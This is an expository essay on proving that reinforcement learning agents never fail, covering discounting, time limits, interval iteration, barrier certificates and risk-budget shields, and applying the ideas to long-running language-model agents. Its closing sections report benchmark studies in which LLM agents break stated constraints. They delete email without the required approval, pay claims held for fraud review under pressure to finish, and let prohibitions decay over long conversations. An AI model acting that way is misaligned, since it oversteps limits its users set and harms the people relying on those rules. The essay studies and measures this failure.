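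### When training stops too soon

A time limit during training can teach an agent to fail at the end. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give a two-state example in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward or jump into the second, a trap, for 1 point. It then loses 1 point for every step in the trap. If the episode ends after T steps, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. With no time limit and any γ above one half, the agent would never jump, because the discounted penalties γ + γ² + … add up to more than the 1 point it gains by jumping.

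The same behaviour appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An agent that knew how many of its 300 steps remained learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

For tasks without a time limit, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends adding the estimated value of the last state when a training episode is cut off, instead of treating the future as worth nothing. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes, with γ = 0.99, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from this method, especially for a four-legged robot and a running one, and notes that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits.

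Hopper's two-hour run is good evidence that an effective horizon of 100 steps can produce safe behaviour for far longer. A likely reason is that a successful hop returns the robot to nearly the state it started from, and a bad one soon leads to a fall.

### Tests that vary the discount factor

Experiments that vary γ have mostly found small effects, but they used tasks where failures come quickly. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter for a cart that balances a pole, using γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 with ten training runs each. The choice of γ had no significant effect on the total number of violations. These values give effective horizons of 50, 100 and 200 steps, and a toppling pole usually falls within a few dozen steps. A test that measures the harm from discounting would need failures that happen more than one effective horizon after the mistake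 that causes them.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that learn by imitation. The robot's tasks last 80 to 120 steps, and the paper uses γ = 0.99 to match the effective horizon to that length. It avoids γ = 1 because every state before the same worst moment would then get the same value, making states near the edge of the safe set harder to distinguish from clearly safe ones. In the one task tested, changing γ from 0.95 to 0.99 altered the monitor's ability to tell safe from unsafe states by less than one percentage point.

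Removing the discount can also make learning fail. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) reports an attempt to learn, with γ = 1, the probability that the Hopper robot avoids falling for 500 steps. The training rule gives a fallen robot the value 0 and every other state the value of the next state. The network classified every state as unsafe when the required probability of success was 99%. A value of 0 everywhere satisfies the rule, and no training example raises the values. Adding a target set provides examples that do.

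### Counting violations over many runs

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* includes one of the larger recent tests. Its method learns a policy for reward and a safety value together, and raises the discount factor for safety from 0.85 to 0.99. The researchers trained five agents in each of 11 simulated environments and tested each agent in 300 runs while an adversary pushed the robot. Each step in violation added a penalty of 1.

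The average cost per run rounded to zero in seven environments and was highest in Hopper, at 0.03. Two methods that limit discounted costs had much higher averages in some environments, up to 17 for one and 153 for the other. A separately trained safety filter also averaged zero in seven environments, but it usually earned less reward.

In Hopper a fall ends the run, so a cost of 0.03 means the robot fell in about 3% of the 1,500 runs. According to *Learning to Locomote*, the default time limit for such environments is 1,000 steps. If the tests used that limit, the robot fell about three times per 100,000 steps. At a constant rate, this would mean a fall about every four minutes and a 95% chance of falling within 100,000 steps. The costs varied widely between the five agents, so one agent may account for most of the falls.

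The zero failure counts are also consistent with a substantial long-term risk. An agent with a constant failure rate p survives n steps with probability about e^(−pn), which is 5% when p = 3/n. A test with n steps and no failures therefore rules out constant rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,500 runs of 1,000 steps, that limit is two failures per million steps, and an agent with this rate has an 86% chance of failing within a million steps. For Hopper's single run of a million steps, the limit is three failures per million steps.

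To show that the risk of failure over a million steps is at most 1%, a test would need about 300 million steps without a failure, or 300,000 runs of 1,000 steps. This assumes a constant failure rate. If a motor always overheats at step 1,001, 1,000-step runs will never reveal it.

### Checking a trained network for all time

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) avoids this problem by calculating with sets of states instead of running the agent. The method starts with all the permitted initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats the calculation from that set. If a new set adds no states to the earlier ones and none of the sets contains a failure, together they form an invariant, which proves that the trained network is safe forever in the model.

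They trained networks for three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, following another car without hitting it, and balancing a pole on a cart. Training episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps in the first two tasks and 8,000 in the third. They then allowed 300 seconds of computing time for each network's proof.

| Task | Networks proved safe for ever | Average step at which the sets stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
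| Bouncing ball | 11 of 11 | 203 to 237 |
| Following a car | 20 of 22 | 467 |
| Following a car, with sensor noise | 5 of 22 | 226 |
| Balancing a pole, 0.001-second steps | 4 of 6 | 27 |
| Balancing a pole, 0.02-second steps | 3 of 6 | 100 |

Many networks therefore remained safe beyond the length of their training, and the successful proofs took only a few hundred calculation steps on average. The other networks may also be safe. A proof can fail because time runs out, or because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and include a crash that could never happen.

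The shape of the sets matters a great deal. In the car-following task, simple boxes were so coarse that they included a crash. Octagons excluded the crash but recorded each car's position on the road, so the sets kept growing as the cars drove on. Bacci and colleagues obtained their proofs with shapes that recorded the distance between the cars but not their positions.

For the pole, they likewise ignored the position of the cart and removed the limits on how far it could travel. Their proof therefore shows that the pole never falls in the model, but not that the cart stays on a track of finite length.

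## Can safety for all time be guaranteed without discounting?

Several methods that use no discount factor can prove that a system will never fail, or bound the probability that it ever will. They rely on advance knowledge, usually a model of everything the system can do. Even with a perfect model, no such guarantee exists unless the risk of failure falls toward zero over time.

### When survival for ever is possible

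Let pₙ be the failure rate at step n, the probability that an agent which has survived until then fails at that step. The probability of surviving for ever is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If the chance of failure at each step never drops below some fixed p above zero, the agent survives n steps with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. The probability of never failing is above zero only if the chances of failure at each step add up to a finite total and none of them is 1.

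Even if the risk of failure per step approaches zero, it can still be too high for the agent to have any chance of surviving forever. Suppose that, from step 2 onward, an agent that has survived so far fails at step n with probability 1/n. It survives each step with probability (n − 1)/n, so it survives through step N with probability 1/N, which approaches zero. If the risk is 1/n² instead, each factor is 1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)(n + 1)/n². Most terms in the product cancel, and the agent survives through step N with probability (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches one half.

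| Failure rate at step n | Survives 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 55% | 50.05% | 50.00005% | 50% |
| 1/n | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |

If a machine's failure rate starts at one in 100 million per step and halves every million steps, the rates over all future steps add up to 0.02, so the machine has a 98% chance of never failing.

In a finite system with a fixed policy, the risk of failure can fall toward zero over time only if the agent enters a set of states from which it can no longer fail under that policy. If failure remained possible from every state the agent could reach, there would be some number of steps within which it always had at least a fixed positive chance of failing, so it would eventually fail with probability 1.

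### Agents that keep trying everything

Exploration can keep the risk of failure from fading over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that learn about an unknown environment and never get to restart in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected discounted reward approaches the best still attainable from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap can therefore meet this standard by getting as much reward as the trap allows.

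Their argument that such an agent is in danger has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give maximal reward for ever after one more try. The agent would miss that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. It must therefore try every such sequence infinitely often.
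2. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε, each separate try multiplies its chance of survival by at most 1 − ε.
3. After infinitely many tries, the chance of survival is zero.

The proof assumes that the agent's actual environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. The proof holds for any discount schedule whose weights have a finite sum.

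The agent can escape destruction only if it eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated because they think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program. When the objective is never to fail, the designer may want exactly this outcome, for example by using a barrier to keep a warehouse robot away from a loading dock.

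Another option is to stop exploring and give up asymptotic optimality. In one example from the paper, an agent with γ = 0.9 can take an action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward. Trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. But if a try at step 100 gives no reward, the agent's probability that the action will ever give one falls to about 1%. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

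Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that the probability of handing over control approaches zero and that Mentee's discounted reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Cohen gives the same advice in the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, saying that exploration isn't safe, so a person or another trusted entity should do it.

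Mentee was tested in 20 simulations on a 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and scored higher on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps.

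This makes the exploration as safe as the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues state that it does not make the whole agent safe. Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The guarantee also compares discounted rewards, so it allows actions whose harm comes far beyond the effective horizon.

### Averaging instead of discounting

One undiscounted method scores a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run. Suppose the agent earns 1 in every allowed state and 0 after a failure, and failure is permanent. A run that never fails averages 1. If a run fails, whether at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000, its average shrinks towards 0 as the zeros accumulate. The expected average therefore equals the probability of never failing.

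*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for finite Markov decision processes. In the earlier choice between a careful action with a 1% risk and a careless one that always leads to failure after N steps, the averages are 0.99 and 0 for every N. An agent that maximises the average therefore picks the careful action, without needing a choice of γ.

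The best achievable average can be computed with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It finds the smallest function g for which some helper function h satisfies, for every state s and action a,

g(s) ≥ E[g(s′)] and g(s) + h(s) ≥ c(s) + E[h(s′)],

where c(s) is 1 in allowed states and 0 in failure states. In a safe cell of the corridor, the agent can stay put, so h(s) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving g(s) ≥ 1. On the slope, h can rise by 1 with each step away from the pit, so g can be 0 however long the slope is.

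The average also has a weakness, because nothing that happens in a finite period affects it. If every policy eventually fails, they all score 0, whether they fail at once or last a billion steps. A designer would then need another measure, such as the expected time to failure.

Omidi and colleagues compared the exact safe set with the discounted approximation of Akametalu and colleagues on a simulated pendulum. A motor had to keep the pendulum within 0.3 radians of upright and below a speed limit while random pushes disturbed it. The approximation was closest to the exact set at γ = 1. It included a few extra states at γ of about 0.99 and 0.98, and noticeably more at 0.97. From each extra state, every policy has some chance of failing.

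As in the earlier tests that varied γ, the differences were probably small because failure comes quickly. Even γ = 0.97 gives an effective horizon of more than 3 seconds here, while an uncorrected tilt nearly triples every third of a second.

The safe set also depends on a limit on the pushes, which Omidi and colleagues drew from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 0.75. Without the cut-off, even a pendulum at rest upright would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of exceeding the speed limit on the next step. No state has a lower chance, so the pendulum would eventually fail under every controller and the safe set would be empty.

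They estimated the transition probabilities from 100 random samples for each of 3.3 million state-action pairs. About 90% of the time, 100 samples will miss a transition that has a probability of 0.1%. They note that their guarantees apply to the estimated model on a grid and not automatically to the continuous system.

### Why a reach-avoid policy may need a lottery

If the only aim is to avoid failure, one fixed rule that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. But Omidi and colleagues show that such rules can perform very badly when the agent has to reach a target and keep its probability of failure below a limit.

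In one example, an agent can wait or try to reach a target. Each try leaves the agent where it is 90% of the time. When the agent moves, it fails with probability β and otherwise reaches the target. If it follows any fixed rule that gives trying a positive probability at each step, it is certain to move eventually, so its total probability of failure is β.

Suppose β is 10% and the limit on failure is 9%. The only permitted fixed rule is to wait for ever, which never reaches the target. But the agent can hold a lottery at the start, with a 90% chance of trying until it moves and a 10% chance of waiting for ever. It then fails with probability 0.9 × 10% = 9% and reaches the target with probability 81%. As β approaches zero, the lottery's advantage can approach 100 percentage points.

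The advantage was smaller in a simulation of a ship crossing a windy river. The ship had to reach a port without hitting an island or leaving the river, but it could also anchor permanently in shallow water. The table shows what the optimal policies with a lottery did.

| Required probability of never failing | Reaches the port | Anchors for ever | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
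| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

When the requirement was 93.2%, the policy with a lottery reached the port 16.0% of the time, compared with 13.8% for a fixed rule built from the same solution. At some other requirement levels, the two did equally well.

### Bounding the probability from both sides

Linear programs become slow to solve for large models, so verification tools often use value iteration. They start with a failure probability of 0 for every state outside the failure set and update these probabilities repeatedly. After k updates, the result is the lowest achievable probability of failing within k steps, which can be far below the probability of ever failing.

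*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) shows how misleading this can be, using a chain of states in which the process starts in the middle. After leaving the middle, the process has a 50% chance at each step of moving one state closer to the end it is heading towards and a 50% chance of returning to the middle. By symmetry, it is equally likely to finish at either end.

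The verification tool PRISM returned a probability of 0.001 for reaching one of the ends when each was ten steps from the middle, although the true value is 0.5. It stopped after ten updates because the last one had changed the values by less than 0.001, and it reported that the calculation had converged. Measuring the change in relative terms gave 0.198 after 780 updates, still far from 0.5. If that end were a failure, an engineer using the first result would mistake a 50% chance of failure for a 0.1% chance.

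Interval iteration adds an upper bound, which starts at 1 instead of 0. The true probability must lie between the two bounds, and the calculation stops when they are close enough. In the same example, the method gave a range of 0.4995 to 0.5005 after 10,548 updates.

This equation also has spurious solutions, so in the corridor, an upper bound that starts at 1 in cells 1 to 6 would never fall. Haddad and Monmege solve this by first finding the end components, which are sets of states where the agent can stay for ever and reach any state in the set from any other. To minimise the probability of failure, they merge all end components outside the failure set into a single safe state with a failure probability of 0.

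After this step, the agent cannot avoid a decision for ever, because it must eventually reach either the safe state or a failure. Suppose it can always reach one of them within I steps, and the smallest transition probability is η. The gap between the bounds after nI updates is then at most

(1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ.

The gap therefore shrinks to zero without a discount factor, though possibly very slowly. In the chain, I is 10 and η is one half, so the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.001 after about 71,000 updates. If η were one in a million, the same guarantee would require around 10⁶² updates.

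The method needs a finite model and knowledge of which transitions are possible, which is required to find the end components. It is practical when both are available. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) used versions of it in the tools PRISM and Storm, and *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides a program with a formal proof of correctness.

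However, a discount can also enter through the update rule. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a variant for models with uncertain probabilities that multiplies the upper value by a factor below 1 at every update. If a state has exactly a 50% chance of winning on the next step and otherwise loses, this rule gives it an upper value slightly below 50%, so the value is no longer a strict upper bound.

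### Letting the equation have several solutions

Discounting removes the spurious solutions of the safety equation. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, instead keep γ = 1 and show that almost all of the solutions are usable if values can only be 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). For a system without randomness, their equation is

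b(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise the minimum over next actions a′ of b(s′, a′).

One solution marks everything as unsafe and is useless. In every other solution, the states with at least one safe action form a set with two properties:

- The agent can stay in the set for ever without failing, by taking only actions marked 0.
- The agent cannot enter the set from outside.

Suppose the corridor has a second one-way door, leading from cell 3 to cell 4. The equation then has three solutions. One marks cells 1 to 6 as safe, one marks only cells 1 to 3, and one marks nothing. Marking only cells 4 to 6 is not a solution because the agent can enter them from cell 3. An agent that learns the second solution gives up three safe cells, but it never enters the slope.

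To avoid the useless solution, Castellano and colleagues start with some states and actions they already know are safe. They train a neural network to classify these as safe, and the agent then explores using only actions that the network classifies as safe. Transitions that the equation labels unsafe are added to the training data. They train the network until it predicts every label correctly, then recalculate the labels, and repeat both steps until the new labels match the network's predictions.

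They tested the new method on a pendulum that must not fall below horizontal. The new method failed less often during training than Fisac and colleagues' method with γ = 0.9999, and its final policy was safe in nearly every test. The older method was perfectly safe only with a stricter threshold, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

This comparison is weak evidence about discounting because the runs lasted at most 200 steps, far less than the effective horizon of 10,000. The improvement probably came from the known safe data and the training method. The theorem also requires the equation to hold in every state, but the network satisfied it only on the data it had seen.

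### Proving safety without computing a value

Safety can be proved with a barrier certificate, without finding the best policy or its exact value. A barrier certificate is a function B that is non-negative at the start, negative in every failure state, and never goes from non-negative to negative under the chosen policy. The states where B is non-negative then form an invariant set, so the system never leaves them and never fails.

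The larger terminal set for the braking car corresponds to one such function:

B = distance to the wall − v²/10.

Under full braking at speed v, the distance and v²/10 both fall at rate v, so B stays constant. A car that starts with B at zero or above therefore stops in time.

For systems with randomness, a similar proof uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. Let W be a non-negative function that is at least 1 in every failure state and is a supermartingale until the first failure. If the process stops when it fails, the expected value of W after T steps is at most W(s₀). It is also at least the probability of having failed by then, because W is at least 1 after a failure. So

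P(failure by step T) ≤ W(s₀) for every T,

and the same limit holds for all time.

Suppose a robot is x steps from a cliff, and each move takes it one step away with probability 0.6 or one step closer with probability 0.4. The function W = (2/3)ˣ satisfies the condition exactly, since 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. From 20 steps away, the robot therefore has at most a 0.03% chance of ever falling. It survives because it tends to drift farther from the cliff over time.

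If a wall stops the robot at 100 steps, it cannot drift away forever. A run of 100 unlucky moves is always possible, so the robot will eventually fall. The proof correctly fails here, because at the wall the expected next value of W is 1.2 times its present value.

A certificate has to hold exactly to cover all time. If the expected value of W can rise by up to c at each step, the bound on the probability of failure within T steps becomes W(s₀) + cT. With c = 0.000001, this bound is at least 1 after a million steps, so it is no longer informative. A certificate also has to hold in every state the system can reach, and checking this requires a model of the system. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

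### Giving the agent a budget of risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a similar condition to control an agent while it learns. The agent maximises discounted reward, but its undiscounted probability of ever entering an unsafe state must stay below a limit p. A shield, a program that restricts the agent's actions, enforces this limit from the first training run.

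They first use interval iteration to compute β(s), an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of failure from each state. The agent then starts with a risk budget of p. Whenever it acts, it must assign a budget to each possible next state, under two rules:

- No state gets a budget below its β.
- The expected next budget is no higher than the present one.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 5% and considers a shortcut. One time in ten the shortcut leads to a slippery place where β = 30%, and otherwise it leads to a place where β = 0. The agent can assign 30% to the slippery place and 2.2% to the other, because 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2% is just under 5%. With a budget of 2%, it could not take the shortcut with probability 1.

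The budget is a supermartingale and equals 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of ever failing is at most p. This holds for any policy that obeys the two rules, including an untrained one. The budget also gives the agent memory it may need, because a policy based only on the current state is not always optimal under such a limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on tasks that included crossing a bridge over lava and playing a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard methods that limit expected costs. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially on the bridge, where the direct route was too dangerous.

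The limit applies to each run separately. In the bridge tasks, the limit was 1%, and training consisted of at least 333 runs of up to 600 steps, so a few failures would have been consistent with the guarantee.

The shield also requires a finite model that correctly describes everything relevant to safety. The model can leave out rewards, such as the coins in Pac-Man, because the agent can learn those as it goes. But if the model leaves out an extra one-in-ten-million chance of failing at every step, the agent is certain to fail eventually, whatever limit the shield enforces in the model, even though the risk over a 1,000-step run rises by only about 0.01 percentage points.

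## What does this mean for AI agents that run for days or longer?

Developers usually train language-model agents without a discount factor, but in episodes that end, so training gives no weight to anything that happens afterward. Several recent studies measure how often such agents break a stated rule, but their runs are far too short and too few to show that an agent could take 10,000 actions without a violation.

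### How developers train language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can act, for example by running a command or sending an email, and then read the result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its training fits the standard framework. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, and usually the only reward comes then. Since a finite episode can't have an infinite total reward, researchers commonly set γ = 1.

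*Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical set-up for agents with tools, in which the agent thinks, acts and reads the result for T turns, then gives a final answer that scores 0 or 1. The approximation that matters is therefore the length of the episode, not the discount factor. If the agent leaves a program running that fills the disk a day later, the score is the same. Breaking a rule during the episode also doesn't lower the score unless the grader checks for it.

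Some methods do discount. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) multiplies later rewards by γ for each turn, following older practice. *ProCredit* (2026) compares γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 and finds that discounting penalizes length. At 0.95, the first turn gets 36% of the credit for a success 20 turns later, but only 13% for one 40 turns later. Removing the discount raised task-completion scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively.

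Discounting can be useful when the aim is speed. In *GEM* (2025), an agent had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and lower values of γ pushed it towards halving the range with each guess. GRPO, a common training method, is incompatible with this incentive, so researchers who use it adjust the maximum number of turns instead.

Test runs give a rough idea of how long episodes are. The runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) averaged 28 and 33 steps on two software benchmarks and 10 on a biology benchmark. The longest had about 200. Leading laboratories may train on much longer episodes, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 200 steps in about half an hour and 8,640 in a day.

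### How long a task can an agent complete alone?

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. The length is the time a human expert needs for the task. For Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, the estimate was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

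A time horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes an expert 14 hours may take an agent only a few.

Newer models are too capable for this test to measure reliably. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take 8 hours or longer. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit, but judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that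 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Results on everyday work are lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolating METR's trend at 80% success gives horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. One reason for the gap is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could also change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly change the growth rate.

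None of these figures is for the level of reliability that a never-fail objective needs. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates. Extending the curve through the two Opus 4.6 estimates would put the 99% horizon at about 9 seconds, but this number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

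### Failing a task and breaking a constraint

An agent that gives up has failed its task but may have broken no rule, while an agent that finishes may have broken several. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, score the two separately:

| | Kept the constraint | Broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | Safe completion | Unsafe completion |
| Did not finish | Safe non-completion | Unsafe attempt |

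Time horizons measure whether agents can complete longer tasks, whereas a never-fail objective is about whether they ever break a constraint. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), for example, finds that the success rate of GPT-5 variants falls from 93% to 7% as simulated physical tasks get longer. This shows that long tasks are hard, but the agents may not have broken any constraint in the runs they failed.

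Shen and colleagues tested whether agents remember a constraint. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the constraint. They ran 103 scenarios five times in each of the four conditions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe completions.

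| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |

Length alone did little harm, since GPT-5.5 did equally well after a long conversation if the user repeated the constraint. The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, which is far less text than an agent produces in a day of work. The study tested only two lengths, so it can't show whether the rate keeps rising as conversations get longer.

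A never-fail objective is a prohibition, and agents may be especially likely to stop following prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules to do something, such as including a reference number in every reply, with rules not to do something. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while compliance with the other rules stayed at 100%. The paper's explanation is that a required phrase appears in each reply and so reminds the model to repeat it, whereas following a prohibition adds no such reminder.

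Agents also break rules they have just read. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying a claim that was on hold for a fraud review. No one was available to grant permission, so the agent had to leave the task unfinished to comply. In half the runs with a rule, the researchers told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

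| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had also written the rule down. Reminding an agent of a rule is therefore not always enough to make it comply. The models' violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

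The pressure roughly doubled the median number of tool calls, from 22 to 41, but longer runs don't fully explain the extra violations. In half of the cases where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before the researchers first sent it back to work.

### A failure rate of one in a million

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and should have a 99% chance of no violation. With a constant failure rate of p per action and independent failures, this requires

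(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99, so p ≈ 0.000001,

or about one violation per million actions. The table assumes one action every ten seconds.

| Actions | Running time | Failure rate needed for a 99% chance of no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 116 days | 1 in 100 million |

Confirming a violation rate of one in a million actions with 95% confidence takes about 3 million actions without a violation, or about 90,000 runs of 33 actions. With full runs of 10,000 actions, it takes only about 300 runs, and the result doesn't depend on the rate being constant within a run. But the tests still have to resemble the agent's real work.

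Most actions give an agent no chance to break a rule, so Shen and colleagues count safety-critical opportunities instead of turns. If one action in a thousand is such an opportunity, a run of 10,000 actions has ten, and the agent may break the rule in no more than about one in a thousand opportunities. GPT-5.5 had an unsafe completion rate of 1.0% per task even when the constraint was repeated, which is ten times that limit. Without a reminder, its rate was 12.4%, more than a hundred times the limit. This comparison is rough because a task can contain several opportunities.

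The failure rate probably changes during a run. The decay of prohibitions suggests that it can rise, but it can also fall. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) measures how long models can continue an interactive story without contradicting it, which tests consistency rather than safety. GPT-5.2 got through the first 20 turns without a contradiction in 42% of runs. At a constant failure rate, its runs would have lasted about 23 turns on average, but they lasted 33. The runs that survived the first 20 turns must therefore have failed less often per turn after that, perhaps because some stories are easier than others.

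Failures are not independent either. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rule violations may cluster in the same way. Suppose an agent misreads a rule in 1% of runs and breaks it with its first action, but follows it in all other runs. The failure rate at the first action is then 10,000 times the one-in-a-million standard, yet 99% of runs have no violation.

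Clustering is more dangerous when many copies of an agent work at once. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, about ten will break it. If the risk instead comes from all the copies misreading the same announcement, there may be a 1% chance that all 1,000 break it together.

The calculation needs neither assumption if p is an upper limit on the risk that the next action breaks the rule, after every possible history without a violation. The conditional probabilities multiply, so the chance of completing 10,000 actions without a violation is at least (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Shen and colleagues also prove, without assuming independence, that an agent is certain to break the rule eventually if its opportunities to do so never end and its risk at each one never drops below some fixed positive value.

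### What carries over from the theory

Doomed states exist in office work too. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and orders more stock than the shop can ever sell, with payment due in 60 days. The shop can pay its bills until then, but it is already certain to go bankrupt. If training episodes last 30 simulated days and the reward is the cash in the bank, the agent loses no reward by placing the order. A longer episode would include the bankruptcy. A grader could also subtract unpaid bills from the cash at the end, which would serve the same purpose as a terminal set in model predictive control.

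Much of the theory is harder to apply, however, because it assumes that someone has written down the failure set. No such list exists for general office work, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. The tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues include versions in which no rule applies and the agent may take an action that is forbidden in the others. For example, deleting a mailbox is a violation only if someone has ordered the company to keep it.

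A long-running agent also usually has no safety margin to measure. A robot can measure its distance from a wall, but nothing comparable measures how close an agent is to sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The rules and the environment change while the agent works, as staff leave, software updates arrive and customers withdraw consent, so an invariant proved at the start may later become false. A learning guarantee would also need the smallest transition probability, which no one can supply.

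The theory is easier to use when the designer can state one constraint precisely. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a language model. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the conversation may be tens of thousands of tokens long, with the constraint near the beginning. The system therefore stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, and its tools check the planned route before the arm moves.

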